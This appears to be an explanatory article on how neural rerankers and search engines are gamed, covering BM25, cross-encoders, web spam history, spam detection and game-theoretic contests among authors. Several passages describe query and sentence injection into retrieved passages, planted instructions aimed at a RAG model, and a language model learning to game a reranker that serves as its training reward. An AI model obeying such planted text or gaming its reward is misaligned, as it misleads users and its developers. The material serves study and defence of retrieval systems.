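# How neural rerankers are gamed through surface cues, by optimising agents and machine-written text

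## How a reranker scores text, and which cues an author can fake

A neural reranker is a machine-learning model that reorders a short list of search results by its estimate of how relevant each text is to the query. Search engines use rerankers to decide which results people see first, and AI assistants that look things up use them to choose which texts to read before answering. A high rank is worth money or influence, so authors have a reason to write for the model as well as for the reader. Repeating the query's words or using a fluent, machine-written style can raise a text's score, though neither has much to do with whether the text answers the question. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing how well such tricks work on neural models and what might stop them.

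### From query to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers it describes the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron" in the films. If that passage were in a collection with several million others, running a large neural network over all of them for every query would take far too much computation, so search systems work in stages.

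*Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes the usual arrangement. A fast method retrieves perhaps a thousand candidates from the collection. The reranker then scores each one with a slower and better model, and the top ten or fifty go to a component that produces the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), that component is a language model that writes its answer from the passages it receives, while ordinary web search shows a results page instead. The Baker passage can climb from place 300 to place 1 if the reranker scores it well, but only if the first search retrieved it, so anyone who wants to game the system has to get past both models.

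### BM25 and the value of a repeated word

The cheap first search is often BM25, a formula from 1994 with no neural network in it. For a query *q* and a document *d*, it adds up one contribution for each query word *t*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{tf\,(k_1+1)}{tf+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{avgdl}\right)}$$

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |*d*| is the document's length in words, and *avgdl* is the average length in the collection. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is a rarity weight. If *n* of the *N* documents contain the word, a common version is

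$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in a thousand of them gets a weight of about 9.1, and one that occurs in a million gets about 2.2. The constant *b*, typically around 0.75, controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. The constant *k*₁, typically between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repeats of a word lose value.

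For a document of exactly average length, the bracket in the denominator equals 1. With *k*₁ = 1.2, a word that occurs once then contributes 1.00 times its rarity weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.38 times the weight, three contribute 1.57 times, and ten contribute 1.96 times. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated.

Each word's score has a ceiling because the formula assumes that an author chooses a subject and then uses the words for it more often than they otherwise would. Three mentions of "Sauron" make it more likely that a passage is about Sauron, but thirty can't establish more than that, so the score levels off. Adding *different* query words can still raise the total, because each word has its own ceiling. An average-length passage that contains the whole question once gets the full rarity weight of every word in the question, whether or not it contains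 an answer. The Baker passage answers the question but gets nothing for "bad" or "guy".

### Neural rankers

Dense retrievers are first-stage models designed to close this gap between words and meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues built one from two copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. One copy converts the question into a vector of 768 numbers, the other does the same for the passage, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. Passage vectors don't depend on the question, so the system computes them all in advance. On real Google questions, the retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 won by 68.8% to 63.2% on SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators wrote their questions with the passage in front of them. They reused the passage's words, which made shared words unusually good evidence.

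A cross-encoder reads the query and one passage together, so it can compare them word by word. In Nogueira and Cho's version, BERT takes both texts as a single input of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A final layer turns one of the resulting vectors into a probability that the passage is relevant, and the passages are sorted by that probability. The network has to run again for every pair, so it is practical only for a short list. The larger BERT reranker averaged 0.365, compared with 0.167 for BM25, on a measure that gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is in first place, half a point if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on down to tenth.

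Text-generating models can do the same job. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, trained the language model T5 to produce the word "true" for a relevant document and "false" for any other. Their reranker, which later work calls monoT5, never needs to write the word out. If *z* stands for the raw value that the network assigns to each of the two words, the score is

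$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

An LLM relevance judge needs no training on relevance. It is a large language model that receives a prompt containing the query, the passage and a grading scale, and returns a grade. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model in this role, alongside dense retrievers and rerankers.

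Two broad kinds of reranker are in common use in 2026: fairly small cross-encoders trained on labelled pairs, and large language models that rank by prompt or after further training. Search companies publish little about what they run, so the share of each is unknown. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* that systems with a prompted language model somewhere in the pipeline beat the BERT-style systems that had led for the previous four years. Small models are still cheaper to run, and MiniLM, a cross-encoder used in many of the experiments on gaming, has only 33 million parameters. Prompted models can also compare passages in pairs or order a whole list at once, while the cross-encoders above score each passage alone. Tamber and Lin tested only rerankers that score passages alone, so their results apply to the other designs only by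 analogy, at best.

### Where the labels come from

Nearly all of these trained models learned relevance from MS MARCO, a dataset Microsoft built from a million real Bing queries. Craswell and colleagues describe how a crowd worker saw a query with up to ten passages that Bing had found, wrote an answer if the passages allowed one, and marked the passages that had helped. About 35% of the queries had no answer in their passages. Together, the passages for all the queries form a collection of 8.8 million.

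The labels are thin. Most training queries have a single marked passage and no passage that anyone marked as bad, and the dataset's makers warn that nobody should take the marked passage for the "best answer". Training needs bad examples too, so the developers go and find some. Nogueira and Cho took theirs from BM25's top thousand. Karpukhin and colleagues paired each question with the right passages for other questions, plus one passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Their training then minimises

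$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

where *p*⁺ is the right passage, the *p*⁻ are the wrong ones, and sim is the dot product. The loss falls as the right passage's score pulls away from the rest.

The BM25 examples teach a model that shared words aren't enough, since they share many words with the question and still count as wrong. But they are ordinary web passages, mostly on neighbouring subjects. The MS MARCO passages date from January 2016 to February 2018, before anyone had published a BERT reranker, so nobody could have written them to fool one. A passage about garden furniture with a question about Sauron pasted into it is unlike almost anything in the training data, and the labels don't directly train the model to score it.

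For testing, researchers mostly turn to the Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses the MS MARCO passages with far more thorough labels. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*, count 43 passage queries with full judgements for 2019 and 54 for 2020, at more than 200 judgements a query. The two sets go by the names DL19 and DL20. Assessors grade each passage from 0 to 3:

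| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |
| 2 | It has some answer, but an unclear one, or one buried in extraneous material |
| 1 | It seems related but does not answer |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the query |

Grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. In the reranking version of the task, every team gets the same thousand BM25 candidates per query, so differences in results come from the reranker alone.

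### Surface cues

A surface cue is a property of a text that correlates with relevance but can be changed by an author without making the text more relevant. Repeated query words are the standard example. Others are fluency, length, and the position of the matching words.

Such cues are useful to a ranker when the text is honest. A passage that mentions Sauron three times is more likely to be about Sauron than a passage that mentions him once, and a model that ignored this would rank worse. The ranker infers the subject from the words, which works as long as the words are there because of the subject. Once authors see that certain words improve their ranking and add them for that reason, those words become much weaker evidence of the subject, even if the model hasn't changed. Page owners on the early web exploited term-counting formulas in this way by filling their pages with search terms,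 a practice known as keyword stuffing.

A BERT cross-encoder still relies partly on matching query words, as Rau and Kamps (2022) found on DL20 in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* They scored each ranking with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards highly graded passages near the top of the first ten. On untouched passages, the cross-encoder scored 69.3 and BM25 scored 49.6. When they blanked out every query word in the passages, the cross-encoder still scored 49.9, about the same as BM25's score on the untouched passages. When they kept only the query words and blanked out everything else, it fell to 31.7.

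So the cross-encoder relies heavily on context and does more than BM25's word matching. It lost 20 points without the query words, which suggests that it relies on them too, though neither number is a clean measure. The model wasn't trained on passages full of blanks, and it may have filled some of them in, because BERT's original training consisted largely of guessing blanked-out words. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) gives further evidence that cross-encoders use query words, by tracing a computation much like BM25's inside the MiniLM cross-encoder. A ranker that understands paraphrase can still score a passage higher for repeating the query's words.

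### Who does the faking

Three different actors can push on these cues, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

The most familiar case is an author who edits a page to raise its rank in search results. The added words may be true. A hotel owner who repeats "family hotel near the beach" two more times in a description may well run such a hotel. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the search engine optimisation market that has grown out of this competition for rank, and names keyword stacking as its traditional attack. These authors usually see only their position in the results. They also need to keep their readers, and their rivals are editing pages too.

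An attacker who plants text has no such ties to the subject. In Tamber and Lin's set-up, the attacker adds one passage to the collection, cannot look inside the model, and wants content they choose to rank first. That content could be an advertisement, a false claim, or instructions aimed at the language model in a RAG system. Tamber and Lin study query injection, which puts the text of a query into a passage that doesn't answer it, and sentence injection, which puts an off-topic sentence into a passage that does.

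A language model can also learn to game a ranker when its developers use the ranker's score as its training reward, even if nobody intends to cheat. Training strengthens whatever habits raise the score, so if echoing the question raises it, the model will tend to do that. The model can also get numerical feedback on thousands of attempts, whereas a page owner sees the page's position change some days after an edit.

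### Measuring a successful manipulation

For retrievers and rerankers, Tamber and Lin report R@1, the share of trials in which the manipulated passage ranks first, and R@5, the share in which it ranks in the top five. (Elsewhere in search research, "R@5" often means recall.) For LLM judges, they report S@3, the share of manipulated passages graded 3, the top grade, and S@2+, the share graded 2 or 3. Each percentage in their main results comes from 485 trials, with five random variants for each of the 97 queries in DL19 and DL20. That is enough to distinguish 5% from 25%, but differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

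A dense retriever ranks the manipulated passage against the whole collection of 8.8 million passages, while a reranker ranks it only against BM25's top 100. A reranker's R@1 therefore measures how often the manipulated passage ranks first once it is on that short list, but not how often it would get there.

Whether a high ranking is an error also depends on what the passage originally contained. A ranker that puts a random passage with a pasted-in query first has clearly made a mistake. A good passage with one stray sentence added still contains the answer. A grade of 2 on the TREC scale is about right for it, because that grade covers answers buried in extraneous material. For sentence injection, S@3 therefore counts clear errors, while S@2+ and R@5 also count results that a careful human assessor might have accepted.

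## What the history of web spam shows

People were gaming search engines long before any engine used a neural network. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spam as deliberate action that ranks a page higher than its true value justifies. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compiled their list of tricks with experts at a major search company. They estimated that 10–15% of the web's content was spam at the time, based on three hand-checked samples in which the share ranged from 6.9% of pages to 18% of sites.

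Under this definition, any change meant to raise a page's rank without improving the page counts as spam, even if the page is on topic. Some professional optimisers preferred to count only off-topic keywords as spam, and they described the rest of their work as ethical. People still disagree about what counts as spam, so every count of it is somewhat imprecise.

### Keyword stuffing

Castillo and Davison (2010), in *Adversarial Web Search*, report that early engines such as AltaVista and Lycos relied mainly on the words in a page and in its web address. The usual formulas were forms of TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25:

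$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q,\;t\in p}TF(t)\cdot IDF(t)$$

In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's version, *TF* is the fraction of the page's words that are *t*, and *IDF* is again a rarity weight. Their example is a 30-word page that contains "apple" six times, so *TF* is 0.2. With a rarity weight of 10, the word adds 2 points. If the page's author replaces nine other words with "apple", the count rises to 15 and the word adds 5 points, a gain of 150%. In BM25, the same change on a page of average length (with *k*₁ = 1.2) raises the word's contribution by only 11%, because BM25 caps each word's score.

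Spammers repeated words, which helped a page rank for one chosen query. They also added hundreds of unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, so that a page matched many queries. The added words helped most when they were rare, because few non-spam pages contained them. Spammers also filled the keywords tag, a field in a page's code, hidden from visitors, where page authors were supposed to describe the page. Search engines then gave the tag very little weight or ignored it.

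Search engines couldn't ignore the body of a page, so they filtered out plain repetition of keywords. Spammers then copied real text, such as news articles, and scattered their keywords through it at random positions. The copied words diluted the repetition, so the filters missed it.

### Links and link farms

PageRank, the link-based score that Google introduced, was partly an attempt to rank pages by something their authors didn't control. A page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it:

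$$r(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+\frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*. Here ω(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets a small base score.

The base score gave spammers an opening, since anyone can make new pages. Suppose a spammer creates *n* pages that all link to one target, and the target links back to each of them. If nobody else links to any of these pages, solving the formula gives the target a score of

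$$r(t)=\frac{1+\alpha n}{(1+\alpha)N}$$

With a thousand pages, the target's PageRank is about 460/*N*, roughly 3,000 times that of a page with no incoming links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe this arrangement, a link farm, as one of the structures that maximise the target's PageRank. They add that link farms had become very common because domain names and web hosting had become so much cheaper.

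Spammers also collected links from real sites. They bought expired domains that other people still linked to, and they published useful material, such as copies of Unix manuals, with hidden links to their spam. In a study cited by Castillo and Davison, Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation.

One answer was to treat all the pages on a domain as a single page, since spammers can add pages almost for free but must pay for each new domain. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed another, based on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. TrustRank uses nearly the same formula as PageRank but gives the base score only to a hand-picked set of trusted sites. A thousand new pages therefore add nothing to a link farm's score unless a chain of links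 from a trusted site leads to the farm.

To choose the trusted sites, the researchers ranked 31 million sites from AltaVista's index by how much of the web could be reached from each one. They took the top 25,000, removed those that no major web directory listed, and checked the 1,250 highest-ranked of the remaining 7,900 by hand. Only 178 passed this check. They wanted sites with a clearly identifiable institution or company in charge, because such sites were less likely to turn bad later.

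The researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with an equal share of the total PageRank. The top group held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They checked 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 they could use, 135 were spam. Nearly 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell seven groups on average under TrustRank.

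This is good evidence that links from trusted sites could clean up the top of a ranking in 2003. One of the researchers did all the judging, though, after learning the job from staff at a search company. TrustRank also couldn't separate good sites from bad among the 13 million that had no incoming links, because it gave them all a score of zero. Wu, Goel and Davison add in *Topical TrustRank* that the trusted sites may not cover every topic well, and that the method favours larger communities of sites.

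A spammer could still get a link from a respectable site by leaving a comment on it. In 2005 the major search engines and blogging companies agreed on "nofollow", a label for links that search engines should give no weight. By 2009 about 2.7% of links carried it, but almost three-quarters of those pointed to other pages on the same site. Castillo and Davison knew of no public study of whether the label deterred spammers or improved rankings. Comment spam continued, and in April 2010 two companies that filter comments reported that 83% and 90% of what they processed was spam.

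### Hidden text and cloaking

A page full of repeated keywords puts readers off, so spammers looked for ways to show the keywords only to the search engine. The simplest was white text on a white background. In cloaking, a web server recognises the engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, and sends it a different page from the one people see. With a redirect, the engine indexes a page stuffed with keywords, but a visitor's browser goes straight to another one. These methods let spammers repeat keywords as much as they like without driving visitors away, though hiding the keywords does not itself raise a page's score.

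Castillo and Davison describe Wu and Davison's test for cloaking. The search engine downloads a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. If the two copies differ, it downloads one more of each, in case the page changes often. A page that stays the same for each type of visitor but differs between the two types is probably cloaked.

An engine could run this test only on suspicious pages, because testing every page would have taken too many resources. Spammers reportedly traded lists of crawlers' network addresses, so an engine had to vary its addresses to avoid recognition. They also moved their redirects into scripts, which most crawlers didn't run, and disguised the code.

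Search engines also punished sites they caught spamming. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de and ricoh.de from its index for deceptive redirects, although both sites had legitimate, high-quality content. Castillo and Davison found that the engines' published rules were short and overlapped only moderately, and that outsiders didn't know in detail what guidelines the engines' reviewers followed.

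### Detecting spam from the text

Links and crawler tests left open how much an engine could tell from a page's content alone. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl that Microsoft's MSN Search made in August 2004. They labelled every page by hand and found 2,364 spam pages, or 13.8%. They then looked for measurable differences:

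| Feature | Link with spam |
| --- | --- |
| Words in the title | Pages with 24 or more were more likely to be spam than not, but made up only 1.2% of the web |
| Average word length | Half the pages with an average of 8 characters were spam, as were all the sampled pages with an average of 10 |
| Compression ratio | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Use of common words | Spam was much more frequent among the few pages that used at least 75% of the 500 most common words |
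| Likelihood of word sequences | Spam was more frequent at both extremes |

A page's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size. Standard compression programs store repeated text as a short reference to the first copy, so repetitive pages shrink more. The median page had a ratio of 2.1.

For word sequences, the researchers measured how predictable each word was from the words before it. For a page with *k* sequences of *n* words, they calculated

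$$\text{CondLH}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(w_{i+n}\mid w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n-1})$$

taking the probabilities from their whole collection. Words picked at random from a dictionary give a high value because they rarely follow one another in normal writing. Very low values were also suspicious, probably because some spam repeats itself so much.

No single feature identified spam well enough. Compression did best, but it caught only 660 spam pages, or 27.9%. It misclassified 2,068 pages, most of them missed spam. The researchers then used all the features to train a decision tree, which sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their best version combined ten trees, with each new tree giving more weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified. It caught 2,037 spam pages, or 86.2%, and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones. About 91% of the pages it flagged were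 spam.

These numbers come from pages that weren't used to train the trees, so they are a fair test of the detector on spam as it was in August 2004. They give little indication of how well it would work once spammers started writing to avoid it. Ntoulas and colleagues expected some decline, and pointed out that a spammer could get past one of their measures by adding common words to meaningless text. They thought getting past all the measures at once would be much harder. They also argued that a detector didn't have to be perfect, as long as it caught enough spam to make spamming a bad investment.

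The human labels also limit how much anyone can conclude from an accuracy figure, because a detector can't be much more reliable than the labels it learns from. Castillo and Davison report that agreement between spam judges was 0.45 in one project and 0.56 in another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Mass-produced pages

Spammers needed a lot of pages to make a profit, and software wrote most of them. Castillo and Davison cite 2005 estimates that a spammer earned a few dollars per sale through Amazon or eBay and about six dollars per sale of Viagra. Few visitors bought anything, so a profitable operation needed millions of page views.

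In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork looked for statistical traces of spam across whole sites. Useful signs included pages of nearly identical length across a site and text that changed almost completely every week. Some spammers were already joining sentences from different sources into new pages, which read better than random words and could match queries on any of the original topics.

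The same three researchers later studied this copied text directly. They broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and reduced the sequences to 84 numbers, to estimate quickly how much text any two pages shared. Even after discarding duplicates and near-duplicates, they found that about a third of web pages shared more than half of their phrases with other pages. Pages with an unusually high share of common phrases were more likely to be spam than not.

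Text from a modern language model should largely pass these tests, at least in principle, although the model's developers didn't design it to beat a spam filter from 2006. The model writes new sentences, so there may be no long copied phrases to find. It also chooses words that plausibly follow one another, so the word-sequence measure should fall in the normal range. Paid writers could always produce fluent, original text too, but they cost much more per page.

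The best recent field evidence on mass-produced content concerns product reviews. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected the results every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*. These dates allow for about two dozen snapshots, enough to see whether changes by the search engines had lasting effects.

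Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate links, which pay the page's owner a commission on sales, though only a small share of product reviews on the web have them. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* also quotes the finding that higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised and showed signs of lower text quality. Bevendorff and colleagues write that updates to the ranking systems, especially Google's, had a "temporary positive effect" on results.

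The study didn't find the steady decline that headlines suggested. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, reports that Google's results had improved slightly in some areas over the year, though a lot of spam remained. Product reviews are also an unusually tempting target for spammers because people searching for them are often about to spend money, so results for other topics, such as medieval history, may look very different.

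### Why the effect of one cue remains unknown

The pattern in the product-review results had occurred several times before. When search engines ranked pages by their words, spammers stuffed in keywords. Engines then turned to links, and spammers built link farms. When engines began to use click records, spammers could pose as ordinary users and click on their own pages. Signals from outside the page were still useful because they were usually harder to fake. A spammer can add a keyword for free, but has to pay for a domain name and needs some luck to get a link from a university.

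The history of web spam doesn't show how much any one cue raises a page's rank. Spammers didn't know which signals a search engine used, so their best strategy was to fake every signal they suspected. A page with a keyword-stuffed title probably had bought links too, so if it ranked third, the title might have contributed everything or nothing to that rank. The search company could also have changed its ranking formula that week without announcing it.

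The same problem affects the finding that higher-ranked reviews were more optimised. Optimisation may have raised them, but a site that earns commissions can also afford more links, faster servers and a better-known brand. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change one thing on a page and hold the rest fixed. Castillo and Davison mention such experiments on commercial search engines. However, a search engine's owner can change it the day after an experiment, and some spammers could run the same experiments for their own purposes.

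Detection rates don't fill this gap either. A detector may catch 86% of spam pages and barely affect what people see, if those pages would have ranked on page 40 of the results. Castillo and Davison warn against assuming that better detection means better results for users, and they found relatively few studies that measured the quality of results directly.

### Old defences and text-only rerankers

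The rerankers described earlier receive a query and a passage of text. Most of the defences in this history need something else:

| Defence | What it needs | Available to a text-only reranker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PageRank and TrustRank | Links between pages or sites | No |
| Treating a domain as one page | The page's address | No |
| Cloaking tests | Several copies of the page | No |
| Checks for copied phrases | The other pages in the collection | No |
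| Click and browsing records | The behaviour of users | No |
| Compression and word-sequence tests | The text itself | Yes, but short passages give them little to work with |

Even the tests in the last row lose much of their value. Ntoulas and colleagues designed them for whole web pages, with a median length of 281 words, and very short pages often got larger when compressed. Pasting in a query once also adds far less repetition than using the same keyword fifty times. Unless the software that strips away a page's colours and layout also removes hidden text, a white sentence on a white background reaches the reranker as ordinary text.

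Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* that search engines can fight spam by combining many features, and that a provider that replaces these with a single neural relevance model has fewer ways to limit the effect of a manipulated text.

Web search engines have reason to keep the older features alongside a neural reranker, and they can do so by filtering out known spam before the reranker runs or adding a link score afterwards. A test that gives a reranker only passages may therefore overstate how well a trick would work on a search engine with those protections. Such a test is probably closer to the situation of a company that runs an assistant on its own files, which may have no links between them and few click records.

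Castillo and Davison explain that search engines couldn't reveal which page features carried the most weight, because web authors would optimise for them until they were useless for ranking. Such secrecy is harder to keep with neural rerankers, because many of them are free to download. An author who suspects that a company uses one of these can score a hundred versions of a paragraph at home and publish the one that ranks best.

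## Ranking as a game between authors: theory and contests

An author who edits a page to rank higher pushes somebody else's page down. The owner of that page can then edit it too, so how a search engine ranks pages now affects which pages it will have to rank later. Since 2015, researchers mostly at the Technion in Israel have studied this as a game. They began with proofs, then ran contests in which students or language models acted as authors.

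### How a perfect ranker can make a collection worse

Most ranking methods are based on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, documents are ordered by their probability of being relevant to the query. This order serves users as well as possible if they all value results in the same way and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others. A system that sorts passages by a reranker's relevance estimates follows this principle.

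The probability ranking principle treats the collection as fixed. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015), in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings*, proved that it can be a bad choice once authors respond to their rankings. Their longer paper, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017), gives the example of a web page with several sections, some containing information that no other page has. If the page ranks low for queries about its other sections, the owner may cut the unique material so that the page better fits the queries they care about most. Users who needed that material can then no longer find it.

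In the game, each author chooses what to write about, and everyone knows what share *D*(*k*) of queries concerns each topic *k*. For each query, the ranker puts one document first, and it may choose at random. Only first place counts, because users pay most of their attention to the top result. An author *i* who writes only about topic *k* has the expected payoff

$$U_i=D(k)\cdot R_i(k)$$

where *R*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability that this author's document ranks first for a query on that topic.

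The payoffs also measure what users get, so their total shows how well the collection serves its users. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no author can gain by changing only their own choice. To compare ranking rules, Ben Basat and colleagues use the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that users lose nothing when authors act selfishly.

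With two equally skilled authors and one topic per document, the price of anarchy under the principle never exceeds 1.5, and no other rule can guarantee a lower figure. The result changes when a document can cover two topics. A mixed document earns only a fraction *c* of the full payoff, because the reader has to pick out the relevant half. Suppose that two-thirds of queries concern topic 1, one-third concern topic 2, and *c* is 0.9. The authors' payoffs are then:

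| Author A writes on | Author B writes on | Payoffs under the principle | Payoffs under a partly random rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic 1 | Topic 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Topic 1 | Topic 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Topic 1 | Both topics | 0.67 and 0.30 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
| Both topics | Both topics | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

Under the principle, a document devoted to topic 1 always ranks above a mixed one for queries on topic 1. If both authors write on topic 1, each gets a payoff of 0.33. Switching to topic 2 would also yield 0.33, and a mixed document would yield 0.30, so neither gains by switching. The third of users who want topic 2 then find nothing. The total payoff is 0.67 out of a possible 1, giving a price of anarchy of 1.5.

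The partly random rule differs in one situation. When a mixed document competes with a pure one for a query on topic 1, the mixed document goes first with probability

$$1-\frac{3c}{2(1+c)}$$

which is 29% here. An author who faces a rival on topic 1 can now earn 0.47 by covering both topics, so crowding onto topic 1 is no longer stable. The total in the worst equilibrium rises to 0.91, and the price of anarchy falls to about 1.10. Some people who ask about topic 1 get a slightly worse document, while nearly everyone who asks about topic 2 gets an answer.

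The example relies on the worst case, because when topic 1 has exactly two-thirds of the queries, one author on each topic is also an equilibrium, and it serves users perfectly. Above that share, topic 1 is each author's best choice whatever the other does. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that a partly random rule still does better than the principle up to a share of 2*c*/(1+*c*), or about 95% here. If mixed documents are worth a third of the full payoff or less, no rule can give a better guarantee than the principle.

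Unequal skill causes a similar problem even when every document has one topic. Suppose a generalist writes well on two topics and a specialist can write on only one of them. If the generalist is slightly better on the specialist's topic and slightly prefers it, the generalist ranks first there, the specialist can add nothing useful, and nobody writes a good document on the other topic. The price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2. With two authors, tossing a coin to rank documents of similar quality lowers this limit to 1.683.

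In all these cases, the ranker has exact relevance values for every document, yet authors still drop useful material because a narrower document ranks higher. Real rerankers only estimate relevance, so authors can also manipulate the estimate. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) lists modelling this situation as its first open problem.

### Whether authors ever stop editing

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies whether authors reach an equilibrium when they change topics one at a time, and only when the change raises their own payoff. Each document has one topic, and each author has a fixed writing quality for each topic. Under the probability ranking principle, this process always ends in an equilibrium, whether authors want to be seen or want readers to click.

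Authors' goals still affect which topics they end up writing about. In one example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of queries. A strong rival holds the first, and the other author's quality is 0.4 on the second and 0.8 on the third. This author would pick the second topic to be seen, since it has more queries than the third, but the third to get clicks, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 is more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

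Authors may never settle on topics if the ranker gives each document a chance of first place in proportion to its score. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this with an example of four authors and three topics. A, B and C start on the most popular topic, and D is alone on another. B joins D, and C moves to the third topic. D, who writes better than C on that topic, follows and takes most of its readers. B goes back to the most popular topic, which is now less crowded, and C does the same. D then returns to his original topic, which is empty and slightly more popular than the one he is leaving. Each of the six moves benefits the author who makes it, and together they return everyone to their starting topics, so the cycle can repeat.

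This is a limited argument for the principle. The proof concerns only whether the authors settle, and the outcome they settle on might leave a third of users with nothing. The proof also requires a fixed set of authors and topics, and a ranker that measures quality perfectly.

Convergence can also fail under the principle if authors are penalised for rewriting. *The Search for Stability* (2023) represents documents as points in space and penalises authors for moving away from the document they started with. Suppose two authors start with the same document, and the penalty for a complete rewrite is more than half the value of first place. Each can take first place by editing a little closer to the query than the other. They keep making larger edits until the penalty exceeds the value of a shared first place. One author then returns to the original document, the other can edit less, and the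 cycle can repeat.

### Students copied the winner

Ben Basat and colleagues assume that authors know the ranking rule fully, but real authors mostly see only where their pages rank. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, tested what people do with so little information. They recruited 52 students from a course on search and gave each three queries out of 31. Five students competed on each query (six on one of them) for eight rounds, with documents of at most 150 terms. Everyone started with an example of a relevant document. After each round, the students saw their rivals' documents in ranked order, and a higher rank earned course credit.

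The students did not know how the ranker worked. It was LambdaMART, which uses decision trees to combine hand-built measurements such as the share of query words in the document. The researchers also penalised documents they had marked by hand as keyword-stuffed and ranked exact duplicates last. Students were allowed to copy parts of other documents.

Only two students never won a round, and most held first place for no more than three rounds in a row. Raifer and colleagues looked at documents that had lost at least four times in a row before winning, and found that they had moved towards the previous winners on several measures. For example, the share of query words rose in documents that had a smaller share than the winner's and fell in those that had a larger one. Winners mostly left their documents unchanged.

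There is also a proof that copying the winner makes sense. It places all possible documents on a line from 0 to 1 and assumes that the ranker's score rises to a single peak and then falls. Suppose a student at 0.3 sees a document at 0.6 win. The peak can't be below 0.3, or the student's own document would have scored higher than the winner. Moving towards 0.6 is therefore sensible, while jumping past it takes more editing and may overshoot the peak. In the proof, this strategy minimises regret, the gap between what an author earned and what they could have earned had they known the ranker.

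The best rankers, including the one in the contest, don't have a single peak, so the proof doesn't guarantee that copying works, though it does explain why a poorly informed author might copy.

It did seem to help in the contest. Using only rounds in which the previous winner lost, the researchers tried to predict the new winner from 15 measures of how each document had changed, without using the ranker's formula. They labelled 87.8% of documents correctly as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for calling every document a loser. Adding query words was associated with winning even when the previous winner hadn't used those words. Since the ranker measured query words directly, this shows that students could find a cue it rewarded, but it is little evidence of how a neural reranker would have treated the same edits.

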